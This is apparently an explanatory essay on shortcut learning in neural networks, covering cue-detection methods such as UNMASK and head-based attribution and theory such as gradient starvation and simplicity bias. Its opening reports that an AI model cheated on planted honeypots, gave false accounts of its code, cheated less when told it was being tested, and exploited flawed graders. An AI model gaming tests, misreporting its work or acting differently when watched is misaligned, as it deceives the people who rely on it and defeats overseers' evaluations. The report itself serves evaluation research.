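Goodhart Labs is building a benchmark of tasks for agents, including "honeypots" that contain a planted opportunity to cheat. It ran the benchmark on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 when the model came out in November 2026. The lab's post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that the model cheated in about 10% of runs on average, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5, the next most honest model. Fable 5.2 hardly ever cheated on most of the tasks, and two tasks accounted for most of the cases.

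At first peralice suspected that the automatic graders had made a mistake on those tasks, because the model's account of its work sounded honest. A closer look showed that the account was false. The model's code used slightly different numbers from the ones it reported, which changed what the solution did.

The lab then took a honeypot on which Fable 5.2 did cheat and added one line at the start of the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. The same line made little difference to the earlier Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. Since only the line changed, the comparison directly measures how much each model's behaviour relied on a sign that somebody was watching.

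Fable 5.2's low average may therefore overstate how honest it is in ordinary work, if it recognises some honeypots without being told. To check, the lab gave it a programming task from Terminal-Bench 4.0, a public benchmark, whose scoring had unintended flaws that a model could exploit. The model did an unusual amount of the work outside the function the scorer measured and tailored its code to the test cases. Based on this and other runs, peralice's impression was that Fable 5.2 exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 does.

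These results are preliminary. The work took a couple of days, and the comparison with and without the extra line covers only one honeypot. The lab chose that line because a similar change had been the most revealing in earlier tests. After a reader's comment, peralice withdrew the post's original title, which had called the model "very, very paranoid".

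## Finding shortcuts that nobody planted

When researchers have planted a cue, testing for reliance on it is simple. They take "honestly" out of the reviews, or remove the line that identifies a task as part of a benchmark, and see what changes. Before they can test a natural cue, they have to suspect it. Thousands of words, lengths and phrasings correlate with some label in a dataset like MNLI, and a model may ignore most of them. Researchers therefore need a way to produce candidate cues and tell which of them a given model uses.

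### From suspicion to test

*UNMASK* automates both steps for text classifiers. On MNLI, the method works as follows:

1. GPT-4o reads 5,000 training pairs in batches of 40, without their labels, and proposes patterns that recur but should not matter to the task. It writes each one as a line of Python code that is either true or false of any pair.
2. A second model, Qwen3-32B, checks that the code matches the description, and GPT-4o rewrites faulty code. After the removal of broken code and duplicates, 172 of 625 candidates remain.
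3. A program counts how often each pattern occurs with each label and applies *Fisher's exact test*, which gives the probability of so strong a link if the two were unrelated. With 172 patterns and three labels, some would pass by luck, so a correction keeps the expected share of flukes among the passes to 5%. Each pattern must then pass again on pairs held back from the first round. The ten with the best scores go forward.
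4. The program looks at pairs where the cue is present but the correct label is not the one it usually goes with. If the classifier still favours the usual label, the cue stays in.
5. GPT-4o edits pairs to remove the cue without changing the correct label. The code confirms that the cue is gone, and Qwen3-32B labels the edited pair without seeing the intended answer.
6. The program compares the classifier's probability for the cue's usual label before and after the edit. The cue counts as confirmed if the probability falls by more than 3 percentage points on average and the fall is statistically significant.

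The first three steps involve only the data, but the last three depend on the model, so researchers must repeat those for each model. They can reuse the edits.

### Negative words in MNLI

*UNMASK* illustrates the problem with the word "never", giving it an odds ratio of 2.86 for contradiction. Its detailed results show that this ratio is for hypotheses containing any of 21 negative words, such as "never", "no", "not" or "don't". The table shows counts for 1,000 pairs with each label, reconstructed from the published percentages.

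| | Contradiction | Other labels |
|---|---|---|
| Negative word in the hypothesis | 316 | 280 |
| No negative word | 684 | 1,720 |

The odds of a contradiction are 316 to 280 (1.13) with a negative word and 684 to 1,720 (0.40) without one. The odds ratio is therefore about 2.8, which matches the published figure apart from rounding. A negative word raises the chance of a contradiction from 28% to 53%.

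These counts don't measure BERT's behavior, so the edits are needed. In one pair, the premise is that both Hindu and Buddhist temples in Nepal may be pagodas. The hypothesis contradicts this, with the reason that "no one knows" the style. GPT-4o replaced it with the claim that the temples "cannot" take this form because the style is "unknown", which still contradicts the premise. Across 421 pairs with negative words, the edits lowered the probability BERT assigned to "contradiction" by about 8 percentage points on average.

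The code also accepted the Nepal edit, which uses "cannot", because that word is not among the 21. But "cannot" is as negative as "no", and GPT-4o's instructions ruled out synonyms. If BERT responds to negation in general, using such edits will underestimate how much it relies on negation.

### Which cues the models used

The method confirmed nine of the ten cues for BERT and six for RoBERTa. Here are five of them.

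| Cue | Usual label | Odds ratio | Fall in BERT's probability | Confirmed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.49 | 15.0 points | Both |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as the premise | Neutral | 3.26 | 11.1 points | Both |
| Negative word in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | 7.9 points | Both |
| Absolute words in both sentences, negative in only one | Contradiction | 8.05 | 10.1 points | BERT |
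| "Always" or "every" in the premise, "never" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | 7.4 points | Neither |

The strongest correlation in the data was not the strongest influence on BERT. The last row served earlier as an example of a correlation that neither model used, but the evidence for that is weak. The test used 27 pairs, and BERT's average fall was almost the same as for negative words. *UNMASK* estimates that a test this small would detect an effect of this size only about a third of the time.

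The nine also amount to only about three shortcuts, because three of the ten cues measure shared words, six involve negative or absolute words, and one is about length. The edits often removed several cues together, so the fall for each cue is an upper limit on what it contributed.

Some of the fall may be correct behaviour. A human reviewer read 50 of the edited MNLI pairs and judged that the label had arguably changed in five, for example because "never" had become "rarely". If a tenth of the edits turned contradictions into neutral pairs, a perfect model would lower its average probability of contradiction by about 10 points. This cannot explain the three cues confirmed only for BERT, because RoBERTa was tested on the same edits and its probabilities fell by less than 3 points. For cues that affected both models, the size of the effect is less certain.

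On two collections of film reviews, the search found words like "superb" and "stupid", with odds ratios around 5. Thirteen of these cues occurred often enough to test, and the method confirmed none of them for BERT. *UNMASK* treats this as the right result, since such words express the sentiment the task is about. However, an edit that removes "superb" must leave the review positive, so a model that only counted words of praise might barely react either. The result shows that BERT did not depend on those particular words, but it does not show that BERT read them in context.

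All ten cues in the CivilComments toxicity data passed for both models. Removing them lowered the probability BERT gave to "toxic" by 24 points (interjections) to 67 points (insults such as "idiot"). When the edits removed only one cue at a time, interjections no longer passed for BERT.

### Using the cues to retrain a model

The lines of code can also sort the training data into groups, such as contradictions with and without a negative word. Developers can then rebalance the groups without paying anyone to label them. The best method the researchers tried on MNLI raised BERT's accuracy on HANS from 52.4% to 65.0% and lowered its accuracy on MNLI itself by about a point. On word-overlap pairs where the right answer is "not entailed", accuracy rose from 9.5% to 55.5%. For the other two HANS rules of thumb, BERT still got most of the "not entailed" pairs wrong. RoBERTa started at 74.5% on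 HANS and gained only 4 points.

A simple word list was enough to achieve much of this gain. With a simpler variant of the same retraining method, BERT reached 63.8% on HANS using the discovered cues and 60.5% using the ten single words most associated with the labels, although no single word can express overlap between sentences. The comparison is rough because the 60.5% figure comes from one training run.

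The search was more useful on CivilComments. Deep feature reweighting, which retrains only a model's last layer, raised BERT's worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8% and RoBERTa's from 55.7% to 72.1%. An earlier study that used hand-labelled identity groups reached 70.1% with BERT. Using single words that passed the same statistical filter gave 68.2%. But confirming the cues by editing made little difference. Dropping the one cue that failed the stricter test improved BERT's result by 1.2 points, less than the variation between training runs.

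### Preference data, reward models and judges

The researchers also ran the first three steps on RewardBench2, a collection of preferred and rejected answers for testing reward models. Besides the teacherly opening in mathematics, they found that headings were associated with preferred answers to factual questions. In one part of the collection, answers of more than 300 words were usually rejected. In another, answers that named a Harry Potter house were more often preferred, surely because of the particular questions included.

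*UNMASK* describes these findings as known reward-model biases, but it did not test a reward model. Some of the correlations may also not be spurious. The strongest, with an odds ratio of 161, was between refusing a request for personal information and being the preferred answer in the safety part. Refusing may be the right response to those requests.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, including the best available. They found that problems with length, overconfidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) persist despite earlier work on them. They also found new biases towards the styles of particular language models and towards the order of the answers.

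Other searches start from a model's decisions rather than a dataset. *RewardExplainer* (2026) took 50 pairs of answers scored by one reward model, generated possible explanations for the scores and filtered them using edited answers. Six candidate biases remained, including preferences for redundant elaboration and for prestigious-sounding language. *BiasScope* (2026) looks for biases in language models that judge which of two answers is better. It alters the answers in ways known to mislead judges, collects the judge's explanations of its mistakes, and has a "teacher" model use those explanations to propose further biases. It then checks which of the proposed biases are significant and adds those to the list for the next round.

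### Following a name through GPT-2

Methods like SHAP, which Zhou and colleagues applied to BERT, estimate which words affected an output but not how the model processed them. Eshuijs and colleagues traced this processing in GPT-2 using actors' names they had planted in film reviews. Their dataset, ActorCorr, consists of two-sentence extracts in which a program can swap one name for another. With names in 0.3% of the training reviews, the name paired with negative reviews lowered accuracy on positive reviews from 84% to 54%, and the name paired with positive reviews lowered accuracy on negative reviews from 70% to 33%.

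GPT-2 has twelve layers. Each contains *attention heads*, which copy information from earlier words to later positions, and a block that transforms the information at each position. To find out which parts carried the planted name's effect on the prediction, the researchers ran the model on a review with that name and again with a random name. They then replaced the output of one part at a time in the first run with the same part's output from the second. If the prediction changed, that part had helped carry the effect.

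The first layer's transforming block and a few heads in the last two layers mattered most. The early block seems to add information to the name, which the late heads then copy to the position where the model answers. Each word's representation in GPT-2 draws only on the words up to that point, so the information copied from the name cannot reflect anything later in the review. The researchers describe this as deciding prematurely. Transferring just this pathway into reviews with a random name reproduced 57% of the planted name's effect on positive reviews and 69% on negative ones, so a good part of the effect travels by other routes.

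*Head-based token attribution* turns this finding into a way of detecting shortcuts. It gives each word i the score

HTA(i) = Σₕ Aₕ(i) × Dₕ(i),

where the sum covers the heads that push most strongly towards a label. Aₕ(i) is the attention that head h pays to word i from the answer position, and Dₕ(i) is how far the information it would copy from that word favours one label over the other. A word scores highly only if a head both attends to it and gets a verdict from it.

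The method separated planted names from random ones about as well as LIME, a popular method that repeatedly deletes words and measures how the output changes. The new method's scores for the two groups were further apart than LIME's, which makes it easier to choose a threshold. It also needs only one run of the model, while LIME needed at least a thousand. But the researchers knew in advance that the names were the words to compare. The evidence on natural cues comes from a handful of reviews without planted names. In one of them, the method gave its highest score to part of the rating "4/10".

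Disabling the late heads cut the average accuracy loss caused by misleading names from 30 points to 6. Accuracy with the original names changed by less than a point. Most of the remaining loss was on negative reviews.

### When a head attends to a cue but the answer stays the same

When the planted names were rarer, the pathway involved more parts of the model, and the most important head no longer responded differently to the planted name than to a random one. Natural cues may well be spread across the model in the same way.

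Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, studied a natural cue, the text that hospitals stamp on chest X-rays. In a widely used image model, they found a head that attended mostly to the corner in 62% of 200 X-rays. Painting over the corner with realistic tissue shifted the head's attention towards the lungs in those X-rays but not in the others. They then disabled the head in a version of the model trained to diagnose. The diagnosis changed in 4.9% of the X-rays where the head had attended to the corner and in 5.2% of the rest. When they disabled three heads, it changed in 9.8% and 11.7%, respectively.

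Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that other parts of the model carry the same information about the text. But the model may attend to the text without using it much, a simpler explanation that fits the results equally well. They first found the head in a model pretrained on ordinary photographs and not yet trained to diagnose anything, so the head's attention to the corner did not begin as a shortcut for diagnosing disease. A better test of whether the model relies on the text would be to paint over it and see whether the diagnosis changes.

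### Why good calibration does not rule out a shortcut

A developer might hope that a model would at least be unsure of itself when it relies on a shortcut. A model is *calibrated* if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right on 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence. The usual measure of the mismatch sorts n predictions into bins B₁, B₂ and so on by confidence:

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ|/n) × |accuracy(Bₘ) − confidence(Bₘ)|

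Calibration on ordinary held-out data can miss the same shortcuts that accuracy misses. The program that rates beer reviews by tone, for example, is right 90% of the time on an ordinary test set. If it always reports 90% confidence, its calibration error there is zero. On reviews from the magazine whose critics write formally and praise every beer, it still reports 90% confidence but is always wrong.

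In *The Reliability Paradox*, Bihani and Rayz (2025) studied shortcut use and calibration in five fine-tuned models, including BERT and RoBERTa, on eight classification tasks. When the models sorted news stories by topic, 92–97% of their predictions relied on what the researchers count as shortcuts, yet the calibration error was only 0.01. Overall, they conclude that better-calibrated models tend to use more shortcuts.

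Their evidence for this general claim is weak. They count a prediction as a shortcut if one of its three most influential words is strongly associated with the predicted label in the data. Such words include "awesome" in a positive review and "President" in a world news story, so the measure mixes shortcuts with sensible evidence.

Some of the calibration errors also look wrong. For one set of film reviews they are 0.44–0.47, although the models' F1 scores work out at 90–95%. With two labels, a model's confidence in its choice is never below 50%, so errors this large would require confidence close to 50% on nearly all of its predictions, even though almost all of them are right. The calculation may have used the probability of a fixed label instead of the predicted one, which would give an accurate classifier an error close to 0.5.

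Calibration is more informative when developers check it separately in different places. *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* (Wald, Feder and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of patients whom a model considers 90% likely to be ill. If 85% of them are ill in one hospital and 95% in another, the model may be using a cue whose meaning differs between the hospitals. The paper proves that, for a simple class of linear models with d spurious features, a model calibrated in more than 2d sufficiently varied environments must give those features no weight. Language models are not linear, and nobody knows d for a real dataset. Developers can still run the check without a list of suspected cues, but they need labelled data from places where the cue's link to the label differs.

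### What each method misses

*UNMASK* can find only cues that can be expressed in a line of code, which excludes most differences of topic and style. In the Shortcut Maze, it could easily express the cue "honestly", but probably not a favourable opinion of the aroma. Head-based attribution doesn't need a description of the cue, but it scores individual words, so it is poorly suited to detecting a style that runs through a whole text.

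People who inspect a model's explanations have a similar difficulty. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained image models to rely on a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They then asked 200 people to judge, using explanations, whether a model was fit for use. None of the three kinds of explanation helped people detect the problem unless they had been warned about the cue. Even with a warning, only one kind helped, and only for visible cues. Some methods also highlighted a cue when the model did not rely on it. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes part of this. It scores explanations differently and argues that some may reveal unknown shortcuts.

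Other cues have a name, but an edit cannot change them alone. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, found that when GPT-4o rewrites a negative review as a positive one, it nearly always corrects the typing errors too. A reward model that likes clean spelling would then seem to like positive sentiment. Their solution is to rewrite twice. For a response y that has the attribute in question, they measure

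R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0)),

where R is the reward, Re(y, 0) is a rewrite without the attribute, and the outer rewrite puts it back. Both texts have now been through GPT-4o, so both have clean spelling and its effect cancels. This works if the side effects are the same in both directions and the reward model simply adds their influence to everything else. *UNMASK* compares originals with single edits and lacks this protection. No amount of rewriting helps where the cue is part of the meaning, as "not" is in "the bridge did not open".

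A language model that proposes or checks cues can also share the blind spots of the model it is testing. Suppose that Qwen3-32B treats negative words as a sign of contradiction. It would then reject many good edits that remove them, because it would no longer classify the edited pairs as contradictions. The remaining edits would be the obvious contradictions, where BERT needs the cue least, so the test would understate BERT's reliance on negative words.

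The proposing model, GPT-4o, has an advantage on MNLI because researchers have written about that dataset's cues since 2018, and it was probably trained on some of this work. Its instructions also include word overlap and length ratios as examples of things code can compute. Its rediscovery of overlap, negation and length is therefore weak evidence that it could find a cue nobody has described. A new dataset with hidden planted cues would be a fairer test.

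## Why training favours shortcuts

BERT relies on negative words partly because they are correlated with contradictions in MNLI, and training pushes a model towards any rule that fits its examples. But a rule based on the core feature also fits the examples, usually better, so something else must make training favour the cue.

### When two rules fit the same data

The simplest case is a dataset in which the cue and the core feature always agree. Statisticians say that data "identify" a quantity when only one value of it fits them, and the *identification argument* shows that such a dataset does not identify the intended rule:

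1. In every training example, the cue and the core feature point to the same label.
2. A rule that uses only the cue and a rule that uses only the core feature therefore give the same answer to every training example, and can fit the data equally well.
3. Held-back examples from the same source have the same property, so they cannot separate the rules either.
4. Where the cue and the core feature disagree, the rules give different answers.
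5. The data therefore leave the model's answers in those cases open. Something else has to settle them, such as the network's design, its starting weights, the training method, earlier training or the wording of a prompt.

*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) builds a dataset of this kind from restaurant reviews. It keeps positive reviews that mention the ambiance and negative reviews that do not, and drops the rest. In the remaining 4,038 examples, a review is positive exactly when it mentions ambiance. A model trained on them learned to predict a positive label when "ambiance" appeared. The mathematics questions whose numbers matched their answers had the same structure.

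Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, retell a thought experiment about a chess book that marks the best move in each position with a red arrow. A network can fit the book by learning chess or by learning to follow the arrows, but following arrows is useless on a board that has none. They add that learning to follow the arrows is harmful only if the network stops there, because the book still contains everything needed to learn chess. Even so, a network that had learned both would need a way to choose between them when an arrow pointed to a bad move.

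The argument does not show that the model will use the cue, since the data are equally compatible with the core feature. It also depends heavily on its first premise, which is rarely true of real data. For example, MNLI contains a few pairs that have complete word overlap but are not entailments. These pairs show that overlap is not the intended rule, so BERT's failure on HANS needs a further explanation.

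The conclusion that factors outside the data matter holds despite some exceptions. As the hundred copies of BERT showed, models trained on identical data can learn very different rules. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, report that training settings can also make a large difference. They trained networks to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, where gender is the shortcut cue. Changing only the learning rate and the weight decay (a penalty on large weights) moved worst-group accuracy by more than 20 percentage points.

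### Does scale supply what the data lack?

One could object that the identification argument applies to small networks trained on one dataset but not to the language models people use. Those models have been trained on a wide variety of text, including enthusiastic formal reviews and scathing casual ones, so on this view they can already distinguish tone from verdict. A user can also state in the prompt which of the two they want.

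Du and colleagues cite comparisons in which the larger versions of BERT and RoBERTa lost less accuracy on shifted data than the smaller versions, and compressed models lost more. In the Shortcut Maze, the Llama models hardly used the country and city cue, perhaps because their prompt described the task. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that developers of large language models rely mainly on large and diverse data, and that nobody has a general solution to the preference for simple features.

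But more data helps only if it includes examples where the cue and the core feature disagree. A million more reviews by the same casual drinkers and formal critics would leave the tone rule as accurate as before, while a few hundred reviews by cheerful critics would count against it.

The influence of pretraining can also fade during later training. BERT was pretrained on a great deal of varied text before it learned the overlap rule from MNLI. Tülu 3 picked up accidental associations in post-training, and even models from 2026 can exploit the wording of MNLI's hypotheses.

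The objection is therefore right about the many cues that vary freely in the pretraining text and that a clear request rules out. It fails when the correlation holds throughout the available data, or when a later, narrower stage of training restores it.

### A two-feature example

The example below is small enough to calculate, and it shows why training favours the cue. It follows a set-up in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020).

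Let the label y be +1 or −1. Each example consists of two numbers, a core feature equal to y and a cue equal to 3y. The factor of 3 means that the cue shows up more strongly in the input, as tone might if it affects every sentence of a review while the verdict is in only one. A linear rule gives the example a score,

s = w₁ × core + w₂ × cue,

and predicts +1 if the score is positive and −1 if it is negative. The *signed score*, m = y × s, is positive when the prediction is right.

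Many pairs of weights classify these examples correctly. The *maximum-margin* rule is the pair with the smallest w₁² + w₂² among those that give every training example a signed score of at least 1. Ordinary training uses gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that most reduces the error. When a linear rule can classify all the training data correctly, gradient descent gradually turns the weights towards the maximum-margin direction.

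Here the requirement is w₁ + 3w₂ ≥ 1, and the smallest weights that meet it are 0.1 and 0.3.

| Rule | w₁ | w₂ | w₁² + w₂² | Signed score, cue agrees | Signed score, cue flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core feature only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cue only | 0 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 1 | −1 |
| Maximum margin | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.10 | 1 | −0.8 |

When the cue flips, the maximum-margin rule's signed score drops from 1 to −0.8, and its answer is wrong. The core feature is still perfectly clear in the input, but the rule gives it only a ninth of the cue's influence. The identification argument left open which rule training would select, since all three fit the data. The preference for small weights selects one that depends mostly on the cue, because the cue is the larger feature and needs only a small weight.

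### What a few exceptions change

If the cue disagrees with the label in 5% of the examples, the rule must also satisfy w₁ − 3w₂ ≥ 1 for those examples. Adding the two requirements gives w₁ ≥ 1, and the smallest weights that meet both are w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0. The maximum-margin rule therefore gives the cue no weight, and it would do the same if there were only one exception.

Training, however, starts with both weights at zero, where every example pushes equally hard. The average push is proportional to 1 on the core weight and to 0.95 × 3 − 0.05 × 3 = 2.7 on the cue weight, so the first step favours the cue by 2.7 to 1. Since the cue is also three times as large, it contributes 8.1 times as much to the score, so the rule gets every exception wrong.

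Later steps correct this, but slowly. The usual loss for two labels, the *logistic loss*, is ln(1 + e^(−m)), and the strength with which an example pushes on its own score is

1/(1 + e^m).

An example with a high signed score hardly pushes at all. Write a for the core feature's contribution to the signed score and c for the cue's, so that ordinary examples score a + c and exceptions score a − c. Once the scores are high, the push is close to e^(−m), and the cue weight stops changing when the two groups balance:

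0.95 × e^(−(a + c)) = 0.05 × e^(−(a − c)).

This gives c = ½ ln 19, or about 1.47. After that, only the core feature's contribution grows, and it grows logarithmically with training time because the pushes keep shrinking. Reducing the cue's contribution from half of the core feature's to a quarter takes about 19 times as much training, and getting from a quarter to an eighth takes a further factor of about 360.

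Nagarajan and colleagues prove more generally that, in a class of easy tasks where the maximum-margin rule ignores the cue, the ratio of the cue's contribution to the core feature's shrinks only as 1/ln t, where t is the training time. The ratio shrinks more slowly when the cue agrees with the label more often.

They also isolated the effect in neural networks. They made two copies of a set of pictures, adding a cue that agreed with the label in one copy and disagreed with it in the other. They then repeated the first copy until it outnumbered the second by ten to one. Repetition adds no new pictures and leaves the maximum-margin rule unchanged. Networks trained on the unbalanced set were still less robust to changes in the cue, both for handwritten digits and for photographs of objects.

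Slow correction does not fully explain why models fail outright on cues of ordinary size, though. In the two-number example, the rule gets the exceptions right once a is larger than c, long before the cue's influence has faded. When c is half of a, a misleading cue has to be more than twice its usual size to reverse the answer.

### Learning the exceptions by heart

It lacks the variety of real data, in which the core feature is not a single number that always equals the label and some examples are much harder to classify than others. Nagarajan and colleagues found that a maximum-margin rule needed larger weights to classify more digits or photographs by their content.

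This makes a mixed strategy cheap. The rule can use the cue for the many examples where it works, and use the content of the pictures only to fit the few exceptions. Let W_all be the size of the smallest weights that classify every example by the core features, and W_exc the size of those that classify only the exceptions. For a cue of size 1, the weight w that the maximum-margin rule gives to the cue satisfies

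1 − 2√(W_exc/W_all) ≤ w ≤ W_all/W_exc − 1.

If fitting the exceptions takes weights 4% as large as fitting everything does, w is at least 0.6. Flipping the cue then lowers the signed score by at least 1.2, which turns a score of 1 into −0.2 or less. If fitting the exceptions takes weights just as large as fitting everything, the upper limit on w is zero and the rule ignores the cue.

Puli and colleagues show an even starker case, in which the model uses noise to fit the examples where the cue is wrong. Each example has 300 numbers. One is the core feature, which always agrees with the label, another is a cue that is ten times as large and agrees with the label 90% of the time, and the other 298 are random. They trained a linear model on 1,000 examples for up to 50,000 passes. It classified all the training examples correctly but scored under 40% on new data where the cue agreed with the label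 only 10% of the time. Using the core feature alone would have scored 100%.

The random numbers are unrelated to the label, but together they identify each example. Weights built from an exception's own random numbers raise its score in proportion to d, the number of random numbers per example. The effect on an unrelated example is a sum of positive and negative terms that mostly cancel, so it grows only as √d. With enough random numbers, the model can correct the roughly 100 exceptions one by one while using the cue to classify the other 900. These corrections don't help with a new exception, because its random numbers are different.

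The model did this with 300 weights for 1,000 examples, although researchers often attribute such behaviour to having more weights than examples. Puli and colleagues prove that the maximum-margin rule depends more on the cue than on the core feature if exceptions are rare enough, the cue is large enough and there are enough random numbers. In text, names and rare phrases could identify individual examples, as the random numbers do, but the proof does not cover language models.

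### Gradient starvation

Suppose a model has learned the tone of beer reviews but not yet how to read the verdict. The table shows how, under the logistic loss, a review pushes less on the model as the review's signed score rises.

| Signed score from the cue alone | Push, 1/(1 + e^m) | Compared with the start of training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 100% |
| 1 | 0.27 | 54% |
| 3 | 0.047 | 9% |
| 5 | 0.0067 | 1.3% |

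If tone alone gives a review a score of 5, the review pushes every weight only about one seventy-fifth as hard as it did originally, including the weights that would detect the verdict. The model then learns almost nothing from the examples that could teach it the verdict, even though the verdict is no harder to learn than before. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) coined the term *gradient starvation* for this effect, which it described in the case of frequent features slowing the learning of rare ones.

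Pezeshki and colleagues formally define feature i as starving feature j if making i stronger lowers the trained model's response to j. They prove that this happens between two coupled features of different strengths in a simplified, linearised network. In a small demonstration, they trained a network to separate two curved clouds of points, and it learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When they moved the clouds slightly apart, so that a straight line could just separate them, the network used the horizontal coordinate and ignored the vertical one. Longer training, other optimisers and standard methods against overfitting did not change this result.

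Their best-known experiment trains a network to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9 when the digits are coloured. Colour agrees with the label in 80% or 90% of the training examples but only 10% of the test examples. A network trained in the ordinary way scored 91.1% on the training data and 23.7% on the test data, while one trained on grey digits scored 73.0%. This is weaker evidence for starvation than it looks, because a learner with no bias would also rely on colour. A quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so shape can predict at most 75% of them, while colour predicts about 85% in training.

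The photographs of celebrities are a better test, because hair colour is visible and determines the label. Blond men made up 0.85% of the training pictures. Ordinary training reached 94.6% accuracy overall and 40.4% on the worst group. A loss designed to reduce starvation raised accuracy on the worst group to 83.2%. But Puli and colleagues argue that this loss works by evening out the margins, and that the proof about starvation does not apply to their own linear example.

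### When the exceptions take over

Starvation affects the examples that the cue already handles. Exceptions keep changing the model as long as it gets them wrong, and can sometimes lead it to learn the core feature. In *When Data Imbalance Helps*, Chou and Hoang (2026) trained very small transformers (the type of network behind language models) on lists of five whole numbers. The label was whether the sum was odd or even, and the cue was whether the largest number was odd or even. The table shows the share of 30 training runs in which the model at some point classified all 2,048 new exceptions correctly.

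| Cue agrees with label | One layer, one attention head | Two layers, two attention heads |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of examples | 33% | 0% |
| 70% of examples | 7% | 43% |
| 90% of examples | 0% | 77% |

A stronger correlation kept the smaller model reliant on the shortcut but helped the larger one. Chou and Hoang suggest that the larger model learned the cue quickly, after which the ordinary examples had little influence on training and the exceptions drove further learning. At 90% agreement, the exceptions' influence was about 9 to 17 times that of the other examples by the end of training. They describe this as correlational evidence consistent with their explanation, which they have not yet tested by intervening.

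The result does not mean that developers should add spurious correlations. When the cue agrees with the label half the time, it carries no information, so the larger model fails there because it did not learn to add up the numbers and check the sum, not because it took a shortcut. Success could also be temporary. With a stronger penalty on large weights, 21 of the 30 larger models succeeded at 90% agreement, but 15 of those later fell back to near-shortcut performance.

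Exceptions discourage a model from relying on the cue alone, but they do not determine what it learns instead. It may learn the core feature, as most of the two-layer transformers did, or memorise the exceptions, as the linear model with 298 random numbers did.

### Simple features come first

In the examples so far, the cue had an advantage because it was larger or learned earlier, but a cue can also have an advantage because it needs a simpler rule. The preference for simpler rules is called *simplicity bias*. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measure simplicity by the number of straight pieces in the boundary that separates the classes. A feature is simplest if one threshold separates the classes, and more complex if the classes alternate in bands.

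One experiment used pictures that combined a simple feature with a complex one. The top half of each picture was a handwritten 0 or 1 and the bottom half was a car or a truck, with 0 always above a car and 1 always above a truck. Four well-known image networks learned to classify the pictures perfectly. Shuffling the vehicles among the pictures did not change the networks' accuracy, while shuffling the digits reduced it to chance. One of the networks reached 95.4% accuracy when it had to use the vehicles alone, so the vehicles were not too hard to learn.

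The digit and vehicle always agree in this experiment, so the result could be a case of the identification problem with a bias towards the simpler answer. A second experiment rules that out. Shah and colleagues gave small networks one simple feature that could predict at most 95% of the labels and many banded features that each predicted all of them. The networks ignored the banded features and scored about 94–95% on new data. Without the simple feature, the same networks learned the banded ones and scored 100%.

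So the networks learned a less accurate rule when they could have learned a perfect one. They also scored at least 98% on the training data, where the simple feature alone could reach only 95%, so they had probably memorised many of the exceptions, much like the linear model with the fingerprints.

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, prove a result of this kind for two-layer networks. The label depends on whether two signs differ, which no linear rule can detect, and a third sign serves as the cue. The network learns the cue first and exponentially fast. The resulting high scores slow further learning, and the intended rule stays suppressed. If exceptions become rarer as the inputs get longer, accuracy approaches 100% on ordinary examples and 0% on exceptions, even with enough data to learn the intended rule if the cue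 were absent. If exceptions keep a fixed share of the data, preliminary simulations suggest that the network eventually learns the rule without unlearning the cue.

*Position* (2026), a position paper on the study of training, raises an alternative to simplicity bias. Perhaps networks favour the most frequent patterns in their data, and simple patterns happen to be frequent. The banded features are evidence against frequency being the full explanation, because they were present in every example and the networks still ignored them.

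### Predictivity and availability

Size and simplicity can both be seen as forms of *availability*, the term Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) use in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* for how easily a model can extract a feature from the input. They distinguish availability from *predictivity*, the probability that the feature indicates the right label, and vary the two separately.

In their artificial data, the core feature predicted 90% of the labels and the cue predicted fewer. They made the cue more available by multiplying its value by a large factor. They then compared each trained network with the statistically best classifier for the same data, so that a network counted as biased only if it relied on the cue more than that classifier did. When the cue was available enough, networks relied on it too much, even though it was less accurate than the core feature. This bias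 was stronger in deeper networks.

They also derive how the two properties trade off in a simplified network with one hidden layer. The network relies more on whichever feature has the larger value of a × μ, where a is the amplification and μ rises with predictivity. Under their assumptions, μ is 1.28 for a feature that is right 90% of the time and 1.04 for one that is right 85% of the time. The network therefore relies more on the less predictive feature if its amplification is more than about 1.24 times that of the other.

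In images, a feature's availability can depend on how much area it covers. When a coloured circle and a coloured square both predicted the label, a standard image network favoured the larger shape, even when the larger shape's colour was less predictive. In another test, networks had to tell waterbirds from landbirds in photographs where the bird itself predicted the label with 99% reliability. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on birds whose background didn't match their type fell much further than the best possible classifier's would have. Shrinking the background or removing its colour made the networks better at recognising those birds.

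Hermann and colleagues find that linear models are almost unbiased, which seems to contradict Puli and colleagues, whose linear model memorised exceptions and was badly biased. The difference probably lies in the data. In the unbiased case, neither feature was perfect and the inputs contained no extra random numbers, so no linear rule could fit every example. Training then settles on a single best rule, and multiplying a feature by ten makes its weight ten times smaller. In the biased case, many rules fit the data perfectly, so the preference for small weights affected which one the model learned, and the model could use the random numbers to memorise exceptions.

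### How far this applies to language models

Most of this evidence comes from models and data far removed from a chatbot.

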